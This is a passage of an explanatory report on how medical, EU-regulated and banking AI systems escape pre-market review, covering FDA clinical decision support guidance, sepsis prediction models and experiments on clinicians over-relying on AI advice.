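# Regulatory exemptions that let high-stakes AI avoid pre-market review

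## Pre-market review and the ways a product can fall outside it

In pre-market review, a regulator or an accredited outside body examines a product before anyone may sell or use it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for many medical devices. In the European Union, independent organisations called notified bodies do it for certain goods. Much of the AI software that reads scans, scores loan applicants, sorts CVs and helps officials decide who receives public benefits reaches users without any outside examination.

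A product often falls outside pre-market review because of an exemption, or carve-out, which is a rule, a piece of guidance or an official practice that removes a review the product would otherwise face. Critics call some of these exemptions loopholes, but legislators and regulators created most of them on purpose and gave reasons. How much scrutiny a product avoids depends on the regime, because medical devices, European consumer goods and bank models normally face very different reviews.

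### Medical devices in the United States

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally*, a device is an instrument, machine or similar article intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the body's structure or function by means other than chemical action. The FDA's *Step 1*, part of an online guide for software makers, defines intended use as the objective intent of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. Their statements, the product's design or the way they distribute it can show that intent. A program that sorts skin photographs by likelihood of melanoma is a device, while one that sorts them by tone for a cosmetics shop probably is not, even if the two share most of their code. The FDA assesses each software function separately, so a single product can be partly a device.

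The agency then sorts devices into three classes by risk. The table combines the class descriptions from FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* with the usual routes to market from FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation*.

| Class | Risk | Usual route to market |
|---|---|---|
| I | Minimal potential for harm | No review: most types are exempt |
| II | Moderate | 510(k) clearance |
| III | Supports life, is implanted, or may pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury | Premarket approval |

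A 510(k), named after a section of the statute, is a notice in which the maker presents evidence that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully sold. The comparison covers intended use, technology and, where needed, tested performance. The maker may not sell the device until the FDA agrees in writing. The older device, known as the predicate, must either have been on the market before 28 May 1976 or have been found substantially equivalent itself, so clearances can form a chain in which each device is compared with the one before. According to FDA training slides, equivalent does not mean identical. A clearance therefore shows that a device compares well with an accepted one, which is weaker than direct evidence that it benefits patients. Only some 510(k) submissions need clinical data.

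If a new device has no predicate and its risk is low to moderate, the maker can ask for De Novo classification. FDA reviewers then decide whether general rules, sometimes with special requirements for that type of device, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Premarket approval is the most demanding path and requires the maker to supply valid scientific evidence, including clinical data, that the device itself is safe and effective for its intended use.

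### Products in the European Union

European law leaves more of the examining to the maker. Conformity assessment is the EU procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. The maker analyses the risks, compiles a technical file and, for some products, judges the result alone. For others, the law requires an outside assessor called a notified body. Legislators choose from a standard set of procedures each time they write a product law, so the need for a notified body varies by type of product. The European Union's *CE marking* describes the letters "CE" on a product as a statement by the manufacturer, so the letters alone don't tell a buyer whether a notified body was involved.

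A notified body is an organisation that an EU state has designated to assess certain products before sale. It must be independent and impartial, and its competence should be checked regularly. But manufacturers may choose any body with the right designation, and the European Commission's *Notified bodies* describes the work as a service to manufacturers in an area of public interest. In the United States, the FDA makes the final decision, so a company cannot choose who does.

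The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies its main safety and documentation duties to high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. These systems follow the procedure for the product, with a notified body if that law requires one. The second is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring, exam scoring and access to public benefits.

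Under *Article 43*, the Act's provision on conformity assessment, biometric systems are the only entry on the Act's list of high-risk uses for which a notified body has a role. Even their providers may assess themselves if they have fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical specifications from the European standards organisations that give a presumption of compliance to those who follow them. Providers assess their own systems for all the other listed uses, so a company can sell a CV-sorting or credit-scoring system in full compliance with the Act's high-risk rules without any outsider examining it first. The European Commission may extend notified-body assessment to these uses, but it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

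### Models in banks

Bank supervisors mostly examine institutions and approve few of the tools inside them. No US regulator approves a typical credit-scoring or fraud-detection model before a bank uses it. The bank validates, monitors and governs its own models, and supervisors can review that work afterwards. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued the current interagency guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It covers, among other things, whether a model is conceptually sound and how its estimates compare with real outcomes. The guidance is explicitly unenforceable, and the agencies promise that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it.

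Capital models are the exception. A bank needs its supervisor's permission before it can use an internal model to calculate its regulatory capital, the cushion against losses that the law requires it to hold. The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires this permission for internal credit-risk ratings, and US rules require it for market-risk models. Supervisors can therefore review a model before use when they think it worthwhile. One likely reason they do so here is that a bank gains directly from a capital model that understates risk. A bank's incentives are mixed with a lending model. It loses money when the model approves bad borrowers, so its validators have good reason to look for that error, but much less reason to look for people the model wrongly turned down.

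### Five routes out

The simplest way for a product to avoid review is to fall outside the legal definition of a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed several software functions from that definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that these include some clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. The software must meet four statutory criteria to be excluded.

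A regulator can also announce that it will not enforce requirements that legally apply, which is called enforcement discretion. In January 2026 the FDA did this for decision support software that gives a doctor only one recommendation, when only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The law firm Greenberg Traurig stressed in *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* that the FDA had not said that such software satisfies the statute, and that the agency's position may change.

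Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act lets a company whose system falls within a listed high-risk use decide for itself that the system poses no significant risk of harm. A tool that only converts CVs into a uniform table might qualify for this exemption.

A product can also fall outside pre-market review when an organisation builds it for its own use. Rules about marketing products are a poor fit for a hospital that writes its own sepsis alarm and runs it only on its own wards, because the hospital sells nothing. The best-known precedent is the lab-developed test, a diagnostic test that a single clinical laboratory designs, makes and uses. The FDA left these tests largely unreviewed for decades. The AI Act is stricter, because its duties also cover systems that an organisation puts into service for itself.

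Finally, the duty may start later or fall under another law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for the Annex III uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also moved AI in machinery to the EU's machinery law, to which the Commission must add matching requirements.

These exemptions differ in how hard they are to undo. The FDA can bring excluded decision support software back under device law without Congress, but only by a formal order, after finding that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It can end a policy of enforcement discretion by revising its guidance. A postponed duty takes effect automatically unless legislators postpone it again. The exemptions also differ in how visible products are to regulators. A provider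 that relies on Article 6(3) must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can request the documentation. A maker whose software falls outside the device definition does not have to notify the FDA, so the agency has no list of such products.

### Why legislators create exemptions, and why critics object

Cost is the reason officials have quantified. The Commission estimated that its proposed changes to the AI Act would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026). Delaying the rules for high-risk systems would account for between €68 million and €204 million of that. These estimates cover savings to businesses and leave out any harm that earlier rules might have prevented. The Commission did no separate impact assessment because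 it considered the amendments technical.

Speed matters too, especially for software that developers update often. *What FDA Guidance Means For Future Of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) reports that the FDA presented its January 2026 guidance as part of an effort to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The chairman of the Senate health committee, among others, had complained that the previous guidance, from 2022, set conditions without a basis in the statute and held back useful tools. The 2022 text also required exempt software to offer several options. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics said this forced developers to invent choices where clinical guidelines pointed to a single best path. That criticism is fair, since adding invented options does not make patients safer.

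Regulators also have limited capacity. The FDA has accredited 12 outside organisations to carry out the first review of 670 types of device. In Europe, when the high-risk rules were due to start, many member states had still not set up their authorities and the harmonised standards were missing. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, counted one published standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. Requiring products to pass an assessment that nobody is ready to perform would effectively ban them.

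Respect for professional judgement explains much of the American approach to decision support. According to the training organisation CITI Program's summary of the FDA's position, exempt software is supposed to inform a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it. On this view, the doctor is the safeguard and a second check by the agency adds little. The argument depends on the doctor's willingness to disagree with the software, and it can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions.

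Critics object most strongly when the party that benefits from an exemption also decides whether it applies. The Commission's original Omnibus proposal would have let providers skip the EU database if they used Article 6(3) to classify their own systems as not high-risk. Niestadt records opposition from the consumer organisation BEUC, the Standing Committee of European Doctors and the EU's data protection authorities. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body that supported most of the proposal, also said these classifications should not remain purely internal. The final law largely met these objections by keeping registration, though with a shorter form.

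Some critics who consider the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive also think that postponing them solves nothing. One is Raposo (2026), who argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU only bought itself time. If that is right, the delay has denied people the Act's protections without giving companies the simpler rules they wanted.

### The law that remains

An exempt product is still subject to other laws. A Class I device that needs no 510(k) must generally be made in a registered facility and listed with the FDA, and its maker must follow labelling rules and report deaths and serious injuries the device may have caused. Makers of software outside the device definition have none of those duties, but consumer-protection authorities can still act against them, and they can be sued for negligence. US fair-lending law prohibits racial discrimination whether a clerk or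 a model makes the lending decision.

Most of this law works only after harm has occurred and someone has noticed it, and harm from AI can be hard to notice. The European Commission's *AI Act* page, explaining why the EU wanted new rules, notes that people often cannot find out why a system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether a job applicant or a benefits claimant was treated unfairly. If a faulty model rejects a loan application, the applicant may see only the refusal and have little reason to suspect the software.

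## Clinical decision support software: the four-part test in US law

The Cures Act exclusion is in section 520(o) of the federal device law, which lists five kinds of software function that are not devices. Four involve little medical judgement: administrative work such as billing, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, and the storage or display of test results without interpretation. The fifth, in paragraph (1)(E), covers clinical decision support (CDS) and contains the four criteria. According to the official text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, software that fails any one of these criteria is a device.

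The maker decides whether its software meets the four criteria, and the FDA does not check that decision before sale. The agency's guidance on how it interprets the criteria is not binding. Congress kept software that meets the legal test for Class III, the highest-risk class, under device law even if it satisfies all four criteria.

### The four criteria

Criterion 1 requires that the maker not intend the software to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a set of heart-monitor sensors. The current FDA guidance, as transcribed in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, defines a pattern as repeated measurements of a signal. Software that analyses a single blood-glucose result from a laboratory can therefore meet the criterion, but software that analyses the stream of readings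 from a continuous glucose monitor cannot. This criterion keeps most AI that reads scans under device law. However, it applies only to what the software itself analyses, so a program that uses a radiologist's written report of a scan can still meet it.

Under Criterion 2, the software may use medical information about the patient, such as symptoms and test results, and other medical information, such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. The FDA expects this other information to be accurate, reliable and supported by evidence.

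Criterion 3 requires the software to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. Nurses and pharmacists count as professionals, but patients and their families do not. Software that advises patients or families directly is therefore a device, although the FDA may choose not to enforce device requirements for it under other policies. The agency readily accepts reminders, warnings about drug interactions and ranked lists of treatments. The main dispute has been over software that gives a single answer.

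Criterion 4 requires that the software be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, rather than rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The FDA recommends that makers identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. It also recommends that the software alert the user to missing or unexpected patient data.

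Two of the FDA's examples show how much criterion 4 can demand. In one, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It still fails because the doctor cannot see which information from the patient's record it used, which variables most influenced the suggestion, or whether the developers kept their training and test data separate. In the other, software ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It fails because users cannot read the full study reports or see which studies best match their patient.

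Criterion 4 depends on how the maker intends doctors to use the software, which may differ from how they actually use it. The software could arguably still qualify even if doctors accepted nearly every suggestion without checking it, as long as the maker had given them the means to check and had not encouraged them to skip this step.

### The 2022 reading and the objections to it

The FDA published its first final guidance on these criteria in September 2022. Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), a transcript of the 2022 text despite its title, shows that the FDA interpreted criterion 3 strictly. Software failed the criterion if it gave a specific output or directive, such as one diagnosis or one course of treatment, or if it supported a time-critical decision. The FDA also treated a risk score as a specific output, so a program that told a doctor a patient's probability of developing a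 disease was a device, even if it used only ordinary data from the patient's record.

The agency based this reading on automation bias. It reasoned that clinicians are more likely to accept an answer when it is the only one shown, and that clinicians in a hurry have too little time to consider other information.

The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, whose members include software developers, petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to withdraw the guidance and propose a new version. MedTech Dive reported that the group wanted the agency to accept software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, and to stop automatically treating software as a device because its use is urgent. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported in *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance* that the coalition accused the FDA of an "end run around" the Cures Act. The coalition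 argues that Congress excluded software that gives doctors recommendations and lets them see the reasons, and set no condition on the number of options or the time available.

In July 2023, Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, filed a second petition, calling for an investigation of whether the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support violated the First Amendment by restricting physicians' professional speech (McCarty 2023, *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*).

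The FDA refused both petitions on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. Ropes & Gray's *The Biden Administration's Swan Song on Digital Health* (2025) sets out the reasons. Because Congress had used the plural "recommendations", the agency concluded that the exclusion did not cover software offering one specific output. It rejected the argument that the software's outputs were protected speech, and added that the guidance would survive constitutional scrutiny even if they were. To the complaint that its rules held back new products, it replied that "innovation is meaningless" without assurance that devices are safe and effective.

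The argument from the plural is weak. US courts normally read a plural in a federal statute to include the singular unless the context indicates otherwise. Congress also used the singular elsewhere in section 520(o). When deciding whether to bring excluded software back under device law, the FDA must consider whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the software's "treatment recommendation".

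The FDA has a better case on urgency, because criterion 4 requires that a professional be able to review the basis of a recommendation, and that takes time. The coalition's best answer is that Congress had already let the FDA bring dangerous software back under device regulation by formal order, and that the FDA must publish its finding and evidence and allow at least 30 days for public comment before issuing one. By using guidance to declare urgent software a device, the FDA reached a similar result without making that case for each function. The agency can reply that this procedure exists for software that satisfies all four criteria. If doctors have no time to check a recommendation, the software never satisfied criterion 4, so the FDA needs no order to regulate it as a device.

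Not all companies sided with the coalition. According to MedTech Dive, Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis detection software, and the Mayo Clinic, which was developing algorithms to detect heart conditions, found the clarity of the 2022 guidance helpful.

### What changed in January 2026

Less than a year after refusing the petitions, the FDA gave the coalition much of what it had wanted. It replaced the 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new text on 29 January with a small correction. The main differences are these:

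| Issue | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Fails criterion 3, so the software is a device | Still fails criterion 3, but the FDA will not enforce device law if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk scores | Count as a specific output, so the software is a device | The FDA removed this statement and tolerates several risk scores in its examples |
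| Time-critical use | Fails criteria 3 and 4 | No longer a separate bar under criterion 3, but still fails criterion 4 |
| Information about the patient | Must be of a kind that clinicians normally discuss | May be less commonly discussed if accepted sources support its relevance |
| Explanation of the algorithm | Logic or methods, data and validation | General approach, data and validation, in detail suited to the user |

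The change on single recommendations matters most, although it is only a matter of enforcement discretion. In a law-firm commentary, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) could not see why the FDA had not simply read criterion 3 more broadly. The coalition got the outcome it wanted, but the FDA did not give up the interpretation that the coalition had attacked.

In practice, the new policy also lets the maker decide that only one option is appropriate, without showing the FDA its evidence. In one of the agency's examples, software that normally lists several possible diagnoses may show only one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The software's own probability estimates can therefore determine whether each patient's case meets the condition for leniency. If an estimate is wrong, the doctor doesn't see the alternatives when they would have been useful.

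The FDA's 2026 guidance omits the agency's earlier explanation for treating single answers with suspicion, which was that people are more likely to accept a lone answer. The FDA gave no evidence in the guidance that this concern was mistaken. The text still defines automation bias, now under criterion 4, and still warns that urgency makes it worse.

Moving urgency out of criterion 3 has had little practical effect. Software must meet all four criteria, so failing criterion 4 alone rules out the exemption, and the leniency for single recommendations does not cover software that fails another criterion. The correction of 29 January deleted a leftover mention of time-critical decisions that did not match the new approach. Even so, the FDA's examples still include several urgent alerts described as failing "Criterion 3 or 4", usually because they also give a specific output.

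Lawyers disagree about how much the updates change. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls them incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger consider them more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA did not ask for public comment first. They accept that the agency had sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they worry that risk scores and likely diagnoses could endanger patients if developers do not validate them properly. Under the new policy, a developer can release such a score without giving the FDA any validation results.

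### One risk calculator, changed one feature at a time

One example in the guidance is software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as a heart attack, for a health care professional to consider. It uses the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and the result of a blood test for brain natriuretic peptide, a hormone that the heart releases under strain. In 2022 the FDA would have classed this software as a device because it gives a risk score, but it now falls under enforcement discretion.

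The FDA then describes two changes to the software, either of which would turn it back into a product the agency intends to regulate. The table adds three more changes, with results based on the guidance's general rules.

| Change to the calculator | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tolerated | Single output, but ordinary data and no urgency |
| Add genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation (FDA example) | Regulated | No accepted support for using the data |
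| Predict an event within the next 24 hours (FDA example) | Regulated | Too little time for independent review |
| Analyse the patient's electrocardiogram waveform | Regulated | The input is a pattern, which criterion 1 rules out |
| Keep the inputs and main variables hidden from the doctor | Regulated | The doctor cannot review the basis |
| Give the result to the patient | A device, unless another FDA policy applies | The user is not a professional |

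The FDA treats a genetic sequence, and even a file listing a patient's variants, as a pattern, so software that analyses such a file fails criterion 1 even if scientists fully understand the variants. A developer can avoid this by using a result that someone else has already interpreted. For example, the FDA accepts software that lists approved lung cancer drugs after a professional enters the specific mutation found by an authorised lung cancer test.

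Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA does not say how far ahead a prediction must look to benefit from its leniency. Other examples narrow the range a little. The agency tolerates software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but not software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate treatment. It also regulates software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings, but gives no time frame for that prediction. The developer of a 30-day risk score therefore has to judge whether it qualifies.

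This gives developers an incentive to predict risk over a longer period. The same model could produce both a 24-hour and a one-year risk for a patient, and only the 24-hour risk would clearly need review. Yet a doctor who sees an extremely high one-year risk might act the same day.

### Sepsis prediction

Sepsis is a life-threatening failure of the organs in response to infection. Treating it is a clear case of a time-critical decision, because early treatment saves lives. In both versions of its guidance, the FDA treats software as a device if it detects sepsis from a patient's medical information and alerts a professional. Hospitals widely adopted sepsis software before the agency had settled that position.

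Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and hospitals choose the score that triggers an alert.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), the best-known test of the model, came three years later. It compared the model's scores with which patients developed sepsis, using 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

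At an alert threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. In 1,000 hospital stays, about 66 would involve sepsis. The model would flag 22 of those and miss 44, and it would also flag roughly 160 patients without sepsis.

Epic disputed the findings. Its own tests had given AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong and attributed the gap to different definitions of when sepsis begins. Epic had used billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to help in treating patients.

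Later work mostly supported the researchers. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the sepsis model and found an average AUC of 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Another Michigan study suggested one reason for the weak results. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model did no better than chance when the researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or tests. The model seemed to be picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, which makes it much less useful as an early warning.

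These results describe the first version, which Epic has since replaced. That version used a simpler regression formula and treated antibiotic orders as a predictor. The second version, released in 2022, combines many decision trees, and Epic revised the method to address criticisms such as the use of antibiotic orders. Hospitals can also adjust the new model using records of their own past patients.

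Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of the model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. It also performed well when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

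False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases also varied from 14 to 37, so a threshold that works in one hospital could be badly wrong in another. All four systems had tuned the model to their own patients, so the study could not show how it performs untuned. The study also did not test whether the model reduces deaths. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 health care organisations, with a total of 731 hospitals, were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

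Some sepsis products have gone through FDA review. In April 2024 the agency granted De Novo classification to Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, creating a Class II category for software that helps predict or diagnose sepsis. Two years later it cleared Bayesian Health's Sepsis Flagging Device in the same category. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) lists the submission as received on 6 March 2025 and decided on 30 April 2026, almost 14 months later. Innolitics' *K250680* (2026) states that clinicians should use the device alongside other evidence and should not rely on it alone to determine whether a patient has sepsis.

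Another sepsis model, Mednition's KATE AI, has an FDA breakthrough designation, according to Medical Device Network. The designation gives a developer closer contact with the agency and priority in review, but does not authorise the product for sale.

CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that Bayesian's officials call their product the first FDA-cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it. If they are right, neither version of Epic's model has clearance for that use. The FDA considers software that triggers sepsis alerts a device, and such software has been used on hospital wards since 2018. Ropes & Gray observed in early 2025 that it was still unclear whether the agency would enforce the law more actively against decision support tools that did not follow its guidance. Uneven enforcement puts companies that seek review at a disadvantage.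 Bayesian spent more than a year under FDA review, while many of its potential customers were already using an alternative supplied with their record system.

### Can a language model meet criterion 4?

Doctors increasingly use large language models, which generate text in answer to almost any question. The FDA hardly mentions AI in the 2026 guidance, so developers have to apply the independent-review criterion to these models by analogy.

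The complexity of these models does not rule them out. Soon after Congress passed the Cures Act, FDA Law Blog's *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation* (2017) argued that a doctor surely did not need to understand the code or the algorithm, only to see the clinical basis for a recommendation, which links might often provide. The FDA's present approach is compatible with this. It recommends that makers summarise the general method, and lists AI among the methods they might describe.

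The doctor also has to be able to review the basis for each recommendation, which is a problem for a language model but not for a simple risk formula. When asked to justify an answer, a language model generates more text, which may not reflect how it reached the answer. A doctor can check whether that explanation is medically sound, and on the 2017 reading that could be enough. The FDA's mammogram example suggests a higher standard, because the software in it failed partly for not revealing the main variables behind its recommendations.

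Developers can get much closer to that standard by limiting what the system does. One of the FDA's acceptable examples is software that compares a kidney patient's record with clinical guidelines, lists treatment options, and shows how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria. A language model could work similarly by retrieving passages from named guidelines, linking to them, and displaying the facts it took from the record. The doctor would still have to check that the passages support the conclusion, but would have the material to do so. A model that answers from its training alone provides nothing comparable to inspect.

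The origin of a model's information may be an even bigger obstacle. The FDA will tolerate software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, if a professional reviews and finalises it. But it won't if the software bases the diagnosis on information that nobody can verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources. Developers train general-purpose language models on huge amounts of text of mixed quality. The FDA's wording leaves unclear whether its condition applies to everything in the training data or only to the sources behind a particular answer. Hardly any such model could meet the condition under the first reading, but a system that relies on retrieved guidelines might under the second.

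Some of these tools may avoid the four criteria altogether. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the radiology example as a welcome sign that the FDA is open to generative AI in clinical documentation. It also notes that the agency had previously treated some documentation software as administrative support, which section 520(o) excludes separately. A tool that only transcribes a consultation fits that description well. It is less clear whether the exclusion still applies when the draft note also contains a diagnosis that the doctor never mentioned.

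A general medical assistant would have the most trouble qualifying. The FDA recommends that makers report the results of clinical validation so that doctors can judge how well the software is likely to work for their patients. A developer can do this for a tool with one task and one group of patients, but an assistant that accepts any question would need evidence across much of medicine, and the developer would have to repeat at least some of the tests whenever it changed the model. The assistant could also receive both routine and urgent questions. Its maker can state that it is not for emergencies, which may help it qualify because intended use largely decides the legal question, but the statement will not prevent doctors in emergency departments from using it.

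## Human review as the reason for an exemption: what experiments show

Criterion 4 exempts decision support software partly because a doctor can check its recommendations before acting on them. The EU AI Act applies similar reasoning to tools that only prepare for an assessment, and bank guidance relies on effective challenge, in which informed staff question a model. All three assume that a person who checks the software will stop its errors before they harm anyone, so outsiders have less need to examine it.

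Human review catches an error only if the reviewer has enough time to check the output, can see what it is based on, knows enough to recognise the error, and is willing to override the software. A doctor who notices a mistake but is afraid to depart from the software does not protect the patient from it.

A weaker premise is that people decide better with the software than without it, even if they miss many errors. That would be a good reason to let people use the software, but it would not show that the software needs less checking, because people might do better still with a tested model.

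### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

In a study published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested how AI predictions affect clinicians' diagnoses. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

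The bias was crude. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The clinicians had the symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-ray, so they could have noticed that the prediction did not fit this evidence.

Wrong AI suggestions can also mislead specialists who read images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The researchers made up the suggested ratings and presented them as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced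 readers did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but they still misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. After a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, the physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

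This is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it looks. The comparison group had correct advice on every case, so part of the gap may be help that the other group did not get. A group working without AI would have separated the two effects. The trial also had no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the course made physicians less likely to accept wrong advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that language models help physicians more when combined with AI training, but physicians could benefit more on average and still be poor at resisting wrong advice.

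### Explanations and citations

In the Michigan study, explanations did not clearly help clinicians resist bad advice. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which mark the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. The biased model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which should have revealed the bias. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with heatmaps and 11.3 without, a difference that chance could explain. Jabbour's explanation was that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap is meant to convey before they can use it.

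Visual explanations add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a visual explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

Explanations in words are closer to what the FDA asks for. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases each in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from the language model GPT-4 as a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over working without AI.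 The other two formats made no significant difference.

Radiologists deferred to GPT-4 most when it gave a list of five possible diagnoses. When its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was sound. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA had treated a single answer as riskier than a list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of other diagnoses. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is less certain than it appears from the headline figure, because GPT-4 was also right more often when it answered that way. In an analysis limited to cases where the model was either right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the gain was no longer significant.

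Developers of medical language models most often offer citations as the explanation for an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied what doctors do with these citations. Forty-six physicians in dermatology first answered questions alone, then read an AI assistant's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions.

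The physicians were less good at resisting the assistant's mistakes. When they had been right and the assistant was wrong, they kept their own answer in 64.6% of cases. They did so 92% of the time when they thought no source supported the wrong answer, but only 34.8% of the time when they thought one did. These percentages rest on only 48 decisions, and some questions may have been confusing enough to make both the source and the wrong answer look convincing. Still, a physician can read and judge the basis of a recommendation, as described in criterion 4, and end up more confident in a wrong answer.

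### Hiring and lending

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report an experiment outside medicine with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if a chosen applicant performed well. Some participants had no AI, some had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans.

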